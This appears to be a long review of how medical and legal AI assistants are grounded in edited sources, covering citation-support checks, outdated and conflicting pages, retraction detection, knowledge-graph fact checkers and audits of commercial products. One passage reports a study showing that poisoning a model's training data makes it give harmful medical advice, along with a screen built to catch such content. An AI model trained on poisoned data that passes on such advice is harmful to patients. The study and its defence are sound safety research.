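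The PubMed answer would probably have passed a grounding check, since the review it cited did support exercise. Only a reader who knew that the review's reasoning doesn't hold for these patients could have seen the danger. The people who wrote the guideline had already done that appraisal. The answer based on the 110 cited works had a similar problem. Although the guideline's writers had read the same literature, this answer suggested an injection into a cluster of nerves in the neck, a treatment the team describes as poorly researched.

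But the small corpus had gaps. The PubMed answer named three kinds of drug for the condition, including beta-blockers, while the answer from the guideline and reviews only advised considering medication if symptoms were severe. A clinician treating a patient with severe symptoms would have to look elsewhere for specific drugs. GPT-4o also rated PubMed slightly higher for relevance, at 50% to 52.5% against the other corpora. A narrow corpus is therefore safer only if users can tell when it doesn't cover their question.

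### A corpus from a single publisher

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a larger curated system on 300 NICE guidelines. They split the guidelines at their headings into 10,195 chunks and combined keyword search with embeddings. The search returned the right chunk among its first ten results for 99.1% of 7,901 test questions. But a model had written each question from the chunk the search was supposed to find, and clinicians' own questions are usually vaguer.

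The team then tested the whole system on 70 questions with prepared answers. The model o4-mini answered them with and without the guidelines, and another model checked how much of each answer the guideline text supported. The score rose from 34.8% without the guidelines to 99.5% with them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.1% with the system and 88.3% when it searched NICE's website instead. Good preparation and search therefore seem to raise the score even when the publisher is the same.

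Seven clinicians from the National Health Service (NHS) also judged the answers. They gave GPT-4.1 an average of 98.7% for accuracy and considered one answer in 70 unsafe. The figures for o4-mini were 96.6% and three in 70. Most of the unsafe answers left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The guideline's wording did not cause these omissions, so better editing might have done little to prevent them.

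Some of the system's success came from leaving texts out. NICE's data service supplied 2,164 documents, but the team used only the 300 guidelines. It excluded the appraisals in which NICE decides whether particular drugs are good value for the NHS. This keeps out any earlier approvals that contradict NICE's current guidelines, but it also means the system can't answer questions about appraisals.

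Layout mattered too. The indentation of a list in a thyroid guideline led the model that graded the answers to treat one instruction as applying only to children and mark down a correct answer about adults. Editors could prevent this by repeating "in adults" in the relevant line, though human readers might find the repetition tedious.

The system's prompt allows the model to use only the supplied guidelines. This reduces invented advice, but it is also a strong form of the instruction that roughly doubled the damage from outdated statements in Ahmed and colleagues' test. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their system would repeat an error in a guideline. Tying a model more strictly to its texts therefore makes its safety depend more on the people who maintain them.

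### A very large medical library

At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues tested a corpus of 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia, 18 textbooks and 723,000 guideline passages. Half of their 200 questions came from patients and half from exam-style cases. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each one with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages, the citations and the answers.

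The experts worked from 1,924 facts that adequate answers must include. The 16 passages retrieved for each question covered only 40.7% of these facts on average. Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and the smaller model included fewer of the necessary facts. Both models also became more likely to leave out a fact when the search found no support for it, even if they had included it without retrieval. Poor search results can therefore cause a model to omit correct information even when nothing in them is false.

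For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned absurdly irrelevant passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. A medical editor would never have put those pages in the corpus. But editing could not have removed most of the other irrelevant passages, which may be sound medical texts that don't answer the question.

The team then improved the search in two ways. The model first drafted an answer, which the system used as its search query. A filter trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments then removed passages it classified as unhelpful. On 1,278 published clinical cases, Llama 3.1 8B gained 5 points over its score without retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 5 points below its unaided score with the basic system and about 1 point below it with the improved one. Training such a filter is another use for experts' time, since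 one set of judgments can help with many later questions. In a small follow-up, however, experts judged 36% of the passages cited by the improved system irrelevant.

These results differ from the near-perfect scores with clean articles in Yang and colleagues' test because every question in that test had an article with its exact answer. An accurate text can still be useless for a given question, and strong models have already learned much of what a general medical library contains. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely cover new guidelines, local protocols or patients' own records, which would help a model most. For an organisation with few editors, those are the texts to maintain first.

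The evidence on corpus size is less clear. Kim and colleagues tested parts of their library separately and found that only the full combination helped with every type of question. Medical references alone lowered accuracy on the published cases. DiGiacomo and colleagues found the opposite tendency with four documents. Both results could be right, because four documents can cover much of what is known about one disease but not all of medicine. Checking which of the users' questions a corpus can answer is probably more useful than counting its documents.

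### Separating editing from everything else

Studies that change only the editing appear to be rare. In the Long COVID study, the corpora differed in size, type of text and, for PubMed, search method. The NICE study compared its system with models that had no guidelines, so it can't show whether careful upkeep of those guidelines mattered. Comparisons of commercial clinical tools usually change the model and the texts together.

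The experiments closest to an editor's work compare old and new versions of the same advice. They hold the question and the model constant, and they find that the old version causes large harm. But they start from known changes and give the model the text directly. An editor has to find those changes among thousands of pages, and the system's search may never return the corrected page. The tests therefore measure the benefit of a successful correction, but not the work of finding the error or the chance of missing it.

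A hospital could run a better experiment by making four copies of its document store. It would leave the first copy alone and give pharmacists a fixed number of hours to correct, mark and withdraw pages in the second. It would spend the same money on automated checks for the third and divide that money between both methods for the fourth. The same model would answer the same questions from each copy, and clinicians who didn't know which copy each answer came from would count the dangerous ones. If editing cut dangerous answers from 5% to 2.5% of the total, the hospital would need about 900 questions per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need somewhat fewer if it compared the answers question by question. The Long COVID study used 20 questions, and the clinicians in the NICE study judged answers to 70.

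## Tests of checking by the model

A hospital that pays for automated checks instead of pharmacists' hours is relying on a model to notice, while it answers, a fault that nobody corrected beforehand. Whether the model can do this depends on what each check compares the answer with.

### What each check compares

Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts this reply to the nurse: "The maximum dose of veldoran is 40 mg a day. Patients over 75 should start at 10 mg." A checking program first splits the draft into separate claims, because an otherwise correct answer can contain one wrong number. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for this step because earlier methods could not trace and correct each claim in a long medical answer. The program can then run several checks on each claim.

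| Check | What the program compares | Does it catch model errors? | Does it catch source errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The claim and the passage cited for it | Yes | No |
| Independent search | The claim and texts from outside the corpus | Yes | Yes, if a sound text exists and the search finds it |
| Conflict | Two or more retrieved texts | Rarely | Yes, if the texts disagree |
| Date and status | A text's labels and the date of the question | Rarely | Yes, if the labels are right |
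| Abstention | The strength of the evidence and a threshold | Yes, if another check has raised a doubt | Yes, if another check has raised a doubt |

The claim of 40 mg passes the support check when the old page is in the store. If the search also returned the new page, the conflict check would reveal the 20 mg limit, and a status mark would show which page takes precedence.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, including whether it is current. Most measurements concern the second question.

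### Do the citations support the answers?

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions that a model wrote from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every tested model received the same guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the section. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. If they supported all but some extra details, the judge searched for evidence of those details in the sections the tested model had read. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims.

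| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotations support the whole claim | Supported after searching what the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 is less alarming than it looks, because most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines and the model had not quoted enough of it. For example, it recommended low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient "started from 12 weeks' gestation" but quoted a sentence that gives the dose and not the week. A clinician would have to open the guideline to check the week, which the quotations were meant to make unnecessary. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, though it scored lower even on sentences of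 similar length.

Of the 401 claims that Opus 5's quotations failed to support fully, 40 overstated the strength of the recommendation, which is a more serious fault than quoting too little. Across all 14 models, the judge found only two outright contradictions among 7,049 claims with genuine quotations. The test conditions were favourable, because every question had an answer in the guidelines.

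These results depend on the judge's accuracy. Two members of the team labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, which matched their labels about as closely as their labels matched each other (kappa values of 0.81 and 0.86, against 0.85). *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical agent trained to cite its evidence faithfully, reports a similar test of GPT-5.5. The model and physicians agreed on 91.3% of 300 cited claims. Most disagreements were about claims that go one step beyond the source. For example, one source advised against a drug when a measure of kidney function falls below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a value of 72 needs no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The model's stricter judgement is defensible in this example, because the passage does not cover whether milder kidney disease calls for a lower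 dose.

Many of these tests were based on SourceCheckup, which a Stanford team released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the team's own summary of the preprint, reports that the team asked five models 1,200 medical questions, split the answers into statements and compared over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 with web search did best, but its sources did not support up to 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In one case, it recommended a starting setting for an older type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only the newer type.

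If those unsupported statements had been spread evenly, an answer with five statements would have been fully supported only $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. The real figure was about half, so the unsupported statements must have clustered in certain answers. The type of question partly explains this. Sources fully supported only 30% of GPT-4's answers to questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. The newer results don't measure progress since then, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the right guidelines, while SourceCheckup's models had to find their own sources.

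### Copying the guideline instead of rewriting it

A model that copies a guideline's wording has fewer chances to distort it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to enforce copying. The model first picks the guideline that fits the question. Software numbers the guideline's lines, the model returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, and the software prints those lines, so the answer can't contain an invented sentence. Asking a model to copy text is a weaker safeguard, since 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations in the test by Zhang and colleagues failed the check against the source.

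GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, answered 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital by selecting lines, and three clinicians from the team judged the answers. They considered 95.8% relevant and found no major omissions, although with 96 answers the true rate of major omissions could still be about 3%. However, 29% included material the question didn't call for. When the team instead asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, the answers were shorter but 16.7% had a major omission. For a nurse treating a patient, unneeded material is usually a less serious fault than a major omission.

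Line selection worked less well on long documents. Given whole NICE guidelines averaging about 5,200 words, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28 words. In a method that did better, one model drafted an answer from memory and a second copied the guideline sentences that supported, extended or corrected the draft. These answers averaged 193 words and contained 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 94% for line selection.

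Ive and colleagues compared several ways of extracting text but did not compare them with ordinary rewritten answers, so their results don't show how many errors copying prevents. A model can also select the wrong lines, as it did for four of the 96 questions, or leave out the heading showing that a dose is only for children. The test used text-only guidelines, while many real guidelines put doses in tables. If the old veldoran page is in the store, the nurse gets its 40 mg limit word for word.

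### Searching for independent evidence

Catching that error requires looking beyond the page. SAFE, a method from 2024, was an early attempt to do this for long answers. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a model splits the answer into individual facts, runs a Google search for each one and reasons about the results. SAGE, which checks short answers, instead searches repeatedly. After each search, it summarises the results, considers what is missing and refines the next query. The added rounds cost more, and its developers consider them most useful when the first results are ambiguous.

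An independent search can find both model errors and source errors, but it needs some way to choose which result to trust. Dozens of web pages may give veldoran's old limit and one may give the new limit. MedCheckLLM, a system that compares patients' records with guidelines, leaves this choice to medical experts. According to *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*, they confirm which guideline applies because the model was poor at suggesting one. Newer models may well be better at suggesting the right one.

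A model can also check the source text itself against the evidence it cites. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge whether a biomedical article supports a claim. Its developers extracted 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, each with a single citation, and used the model to look for statements that the cited article didn't support. Human review confirmed 32 cases in which the article contradicted the guideline, or about one statement in 1,800. The real number is probably higher, because the model may have missed some contradictions. Comparing an assistant's answer with the guideline would not have revealed these errors, because they were in the guideline itself.

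### Conflicting and outdated sources

When a search returns an old and a new version of the same page, the model must work out which one applies. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant date can mislead it. Each model received two revisions of a Wikipedia page, for instance one that put an ice hockey player in Columbus and a later one that put him in Boston. Each revision carried its revision date and a collection date, which records when software fetched the copy. Fetching an old page today doesn't make its contents newer, so the collection date should not affect the answer.

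The team gave one revision a collection date matching the date in the question and the other a collection date one day later, then swapped the dates. On 595 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. On a separate set of 128 pages, an instruction to ignore the collection date hardly helped. When Qwen3.5 could reason before answering, its accuracy loss shrank from 30 points to 11.

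Nearly all the newest models avoided the mistake. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 pages, a difference that could be due to chance. On made-up records, Fable 5.1 lost 14 points when set to low effort, but mainly because it gave longer answers or mentioned both versions. The current answer still appeared in 99.6% of its replies. So a strong model can use revision dates correctly when given both versions, but a hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers can't assume that its model will do the same.

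A simple software rule also helped the open models. For questions about the earlier date, the software discarded the newer revision, which did not yet exist at that date, before the model saw it. This raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. The rule needs correct dates and a record of which pages are versions of the same document. Somebody would have to supply that record in a hospital store where the old page is titled "Veldoran dosing" and the new one "Analgesic limits 2026".

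Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as superseded or uncertain and still followed it in their answer. A status check is therefore safer if software removes the old page than if it only warns the model. The same team also tested two large models that had been told explicitly when old advice stopped applying. They swapped the models' internal state at the date of the question between a prompt in which the advice was still valid and one in which it had lapsed. The preferred answer changed accordingly, while the same swap at an unchanged date had almost no effect, so the models were using the date of the question to decide.

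Tests of conflict detection can build in an assumption about which source is right. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the model is given a misleading passage and a retrieved official document, and scores well if its answer follows the official one. This scoring is usually sensible, but a model that correctly rejected a typing error in the official text would lose marks.

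### Do models notice that a paper has been retracted?

A retraction, a journal's public withdrawal of a paper, is a hard test of a status check because the paper's own text may stay the same. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All had attracted wide attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

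Asking all three models would have added little. All three failed to recognise the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their misses had been unrelated. Models that learn from similar texts tend to have the same gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

When the models wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in its title or abstract. They had apparently relied on the text they were given rather than on their training. Three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles were included in the comparison set by mistake, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. In this tiny sample, a label that took a publisher seconds to add worked better than what the models had learned in training, which fits the results on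 dates.

False alarms were rare, at 55 in about 49,000 answers on unretracted papers. The models were much worse at judging quality directly. When Thelwall asked whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3's answer was yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal, which would not help an editor find the flawed ones.

An earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues (2025) suggested that offline models may never take retractions into account when they answer questions on a paper's subject. Both studies concern models without web access. A system that looks up every cited paper in a current list of retractions should do far better, but it would rely on the people who keep the list.

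### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Some checks replace documents with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a link marked "treats" from a drug to a disease. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker of this kind called FAITH. A model first turns the answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object. Software matches the subject and object to entries in the graph, which combines over 200 medical vocabularies and has 3.4 million concepts, and finds the shortest path between them. Part of the score measures how closely the relations along the path resemble the one in the claim:

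$$S(p,t) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\cos(r_i, \hat{r})$$

Here $p$ is a path through $k$ concepts, $t$ is the claim, $r_i$ are the relations on the path and $\hat{r}$ is the relation in the claim. The cosine compares the embeddings of $r_i$ and $\hat{r}$ and is close to 1 when the two relations have similar meanings. The full score also gives less weight to long paths and to paths through very general concepts. Embeddings can place opposites close together, so "indication" and "contraindication" may score as more similar than they should.

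FAITH's scores agreed fairly well with those of 20 British clinicians (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect). The claim that a clinician considered the worst in an answer was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also used the score to decide when a system should decline to answer. When they withheld GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers to medical exam questions, accuracy on the rest rose more than when they withheld the answers the model was least certain about. They withheld between 5% and 50% of the answers, and at 50%, half of the users would get no reply.

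In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar screen after showing that misinformation in training data can make a model give harmful medical advice. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their test. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's senior researcher works, it runs in near-real time on ordinary computers and can check any model's output.

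The screen also raises false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught ($R$) with the share of alarms that are correct ($P$), was 85.7%, so

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

One in five of the screen's alarms was false. The proportion would be much higher in ordinary use, where most content is harmless. If half of the test material was harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless half. If only 1% of the content were harmful and the screen's error rates stayed the same, 4% of its alarms would be correct. A hospital could use the screen to trigger a second check, but staff who had to read every alarm would soon ignore them.

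Both screens depend on a reference that somebody maintains. If a claim's terms aren't in the graph, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a fifth of the concepts or added many false links, the results got worse. An outdated link could do more harm than a missing one, because the screen might pass the old advice and flag the new advice as an error.

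### When the check relies on the same faulty text

The main argument against verification by the model is that a faulty text will pass a check against itself. Suppose that source errors spoil 2% of an assistant's answers and model errors spoil another 4%. If $s$ and $m$ are these two shares and a support check catches a share $c$ of the model errors, the share of wrong answers left is

$$s + (1-c)\,m$$

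A check that catches 90% of model errors reduces the total error rate from 6% to 2.4%. A perfect check reduces it only to 2%, because the remaining errors don't come from the model.

This argument rests more on logic than on experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully supported claim can be wrong because its source is outdated, but they didn't plant outdated guidelines to see how many claims would pass. RAGSTRESS and similar experiments show that models often repeat faulty texts. How much this matters in practice depends on $s$. In a well-kept collection such as the 300 NICE guidelines, model errors are most of the problem, and support checks or copied wording can reduce them. The same methods mostly pass on old advice when the collection is neglected.

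The reply is that a capable model can search the web instead of relying on the store, and give the nurse the new limit of 20 mg. To do so, it must check a stored page that looks normal, search in the right place, find the committee's new page and use it instead of the old one.

The measurements best support the reply on choosing between the two pages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 chose well between dated revisions, but a single misleading document was usually enough to mislead the research agents in DRNOISE. Those agents ran on older models and had a harder task than comparing two dated versions of one page, so the newest models might be misled less often. But a wider search still brings in more bad pages along with the good ones.

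There is much less evidence on whether a model would treat the old page as possibly outdated. What it learned in training could lead it to do so, but that knowledge is weakest on recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models about medical advice without giving them any documents. The models were almost always right about changes that doctors had settled years before. On recent changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and a small Qwen model 61%. Developers could instead make the system search the web for every claim, though each question would add to the cost. Even if the system then found the new page 90% of the time and used it instead of the old one in 90% of those cases, it would correct only 81% of the outdated answers.

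The reply also works only if a better text exists somewhere. For national drug limits, a committee has usually published and dated one, so the nurse benefits from that committee's editors when her own hospital's editors have fallen behind. One of the questions in the test by Ive and colleagues was whom to call for an urgent procedure to drain fluid from the abdomen. If that phone number changes and nobody updates the hospital's page, there may be no other page for a model to find.

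## Audits and comparisons of products built on edited sources

Lawyers and doctors can buy AI systems that search professionally edited collections. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers in the United States, launched such systems in late 2023 and early 2024, and the clinical reference work UpToDate now has one called Expert AI. The texts, the search and the model are sold as one product, so it is hard to tell how much of an audit's result is due to the editors.

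### The 2024 audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal products with 202 queries in the spring of 2024. They registered the queries in advance, so they couldn't choose queries based on which ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

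Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters's AI-Assisted Research, on Westlaw, searched cases and statutes along with Westlaw's headnotes and citator flags. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only practical guides that more than 650 attorneys write and edit.

The companies had advertised that their products avoided hallucinations, but they used the word in different ways. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which meant that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues used a broader definition and sorted the answers into three groups:

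- Hallucinated: the answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support it.
- Incomplete: the product declines to answer, misses the question, or gives a correct answer without citing anything for its main points.
- Accurate: the answer is correct and its citations support it.

This is stricter than an ordinary support check, because an answer that faithfully repeats a passage from the wrong jurisdiction counts as hallucinated.

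Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and hallucinated on 17%. The Westlaw tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the queries and hallucinated on more than one in six. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half for each of the other two products, both from Thomson Reuters. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents.

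Westlaw's high hallucination rate came partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly over the words, a 350-word Lexis answer would have a $1 - 0.83^{350/219} \approx 26\%$ chance of containing a hallucination. On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two products.

### How an overruled rule got past the citator

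One query concerned the standard courts use to review abortion restrictions. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, almost two years before the audit. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that was still valid but described *Casey*.

The editors had had plenty of time to mark *Casey* as overruled, and LexisNexis uses its citator, Shepard's, to check the product's citations. But a citator marks whole cases, and the retrieved passage came from a different case that deserved no warning. The same could happen at the veldoran hospital if someone withdrew the old dosing page but left a sentence about the 40 mg limit in an otherwise sound ward handbook. Software could use the citator's records to attach a warning to any passage that discusses *Casey*.

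Better marks would not have prevented some of the other errors. Lexis+ AI described the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool gave an answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. It also reported the opposite of the US Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and it sometimes presented a party's argument as the court's ruling. These are mostly model errors, since the products had the correct texts in their collections but misstated them.

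### The dispute over which product the team tested

The first version of the audit, published in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics called this unfair because the researchers had compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a much narrower product. According to the legal technology blog LawSites, the audit also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's statement that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool. A law firm's research director asked the Westlaw tool one of the audit's failed questions and got the right answer.

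Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the team added the tool to the study. It gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often. The critics were therefore right that the study had first tested the wrong product, but the results for the right one did not support the company's claim about hallucinations.

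LexisNexis said its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. The figures are now out of date anyway. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online legal research journal, points out that the audit predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

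In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, one of the newer generation of products. The cases cited were real. This resembles what the 2024 audit found, but a single brief can't show how often the current products make such errors. Magesh and colleagues published their queries, outputs and labels, so researchers with subscriptions could repeat the test. They would have to update answers where the law has changed and add new queries, because newer models may have been trained on the old ones.

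### Two clinical comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026 two studies compared clinical products with general-purpose models that could search the web. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), at the hospital system NYU Langone, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in Nature Medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from medical literature. The table compares the parts of the two studies that used real questions and human raters.

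| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal version of GPT | 620 that physicians had asked OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
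| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Higher ratings | General models | OpenEvidence |

In the NYU study, three raters scored each answer without knowing which system wrote it. Among the general models, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17, about the same as the free AI summaries in Google Search (3.27). All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products.

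UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%. A refusal doesn't help a clinician, but it is safer than a wrong answer, so an average score that includes refusals is hard to interpret. If the raters gave every refusal a 1, UpToDate's other answers averaged $(3.17 - 0.19)/0.81 \approx 3.68$, slightly above Gemini's overall score. If they gave every refusal a 2, the average is 3.44, below all three general models. UpToDate's low score may therefore reflect its refusals more than the quality of its answers.

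The raters also flagged answers that were harmful or contained hallucinations, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. But 100 questions are too few to rule out an important difference in rare events. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 3% to 8%, the team would have needed about 320 questions per system.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, which Vishwanath and colleagues took to mean that its weakness was communication and not knowledge. The raters' comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this view. The team sorted them by type of error for the journal's *Peer Review File*. OpenEvidence had 13 comments about disorganised answers, but also 12 about missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general model. It had only four about factual errors, roughly the same as GPT-5.2 and Claude with three each.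 Comments were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards, so the counts are only tentative evidence that the product's main fault was leaving things out, which is rarely a sign that the source text was wrong.

### Where OpenEvidence came out ahead

Feng and colleagues showed each physician two anonymous answers and asked which was better on each of the five criteria. Their main measure is the win difference:

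$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Ties count as neither wins nor losses, and the analysis gives each opponent equal weight. Scores can range from −100% for a system that always lost to 100% for one that always won. The table gives the results, in percentage points, from the physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
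|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |

OpenEvidence had a consistent but often small advantage, and many comparisons ended in ties. Physicians rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equally accurate in 40%. When the analysis counted only "much better" ratings as wins, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank from 24.7 to 9.6 points.

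GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because its answers were shorter, as they were in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was the longer one, its accuracy result was close to zero instead of strongly negative. OpenEvidence stayed ahead on accuracy even when its answers were shorter, so length can't explain its whole lead.

The accuracy ratings probably reflect a quick professional judgment more than a check of the facts. Half of the comparisons took the physicians 127 seconds or less, including the time to read two answers and rate them on five criteria. The physicians in the main analysis also rated source quality and verifiability, even though they saw no citations. Agreement between raters on verifiability was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.09). Among physicians who saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead in source quality rose to 59 points.

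Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any was invented. Three abstracts had attribution errors. Like the promise about linked citations in law, this finding concerns whether the sources are real. The study didn't test whether they support the answers.

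### Why the results clash

Newer versions of the general models probably don't explain the different results. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average in the first and lost to OpenEvidence in the second. OpenEvidence may have changed more. The NYU team used it in September 2025 and February 2026, while Feng and colleagues used the version available on 15 June 2026. Neither study can show how much it improved in between.

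The choice of criteria also explains only part of the disagreement. The NYU study rated clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, and Feng and colleagues rated source quality, where it did best. But both studies also rated accuracy and completeness, and OpenEvidence led on both in Feng and colleagues' study. The disagreement is therefore real, though the different criteria may have made it look larger.

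The source of the questions probably had more effect. Each study used questions that clinicians had asked one of the competing types of tool, and people tend to ask a tool the questions they expect it to handle well. Feng and colleagues checked for this by adding 187 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14.1 points instead of 24.7. The smaller lead is consistent with the source of the questions affecting the results, though the difference between the two leads could be due to chance.

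Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, gave another reason in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the health news site STAT. He said NYU's physicians asked short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. However, the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues published are also short, usually a single sentence.

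The raters also differed. The NYU study had 12 physicians, whose specialties did not necessarily match the questions. Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions by specialty, but only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the survey. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, and familiarity may have helped the product. Across both display formats, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and by 22.6 points among physicians who had never had an account.

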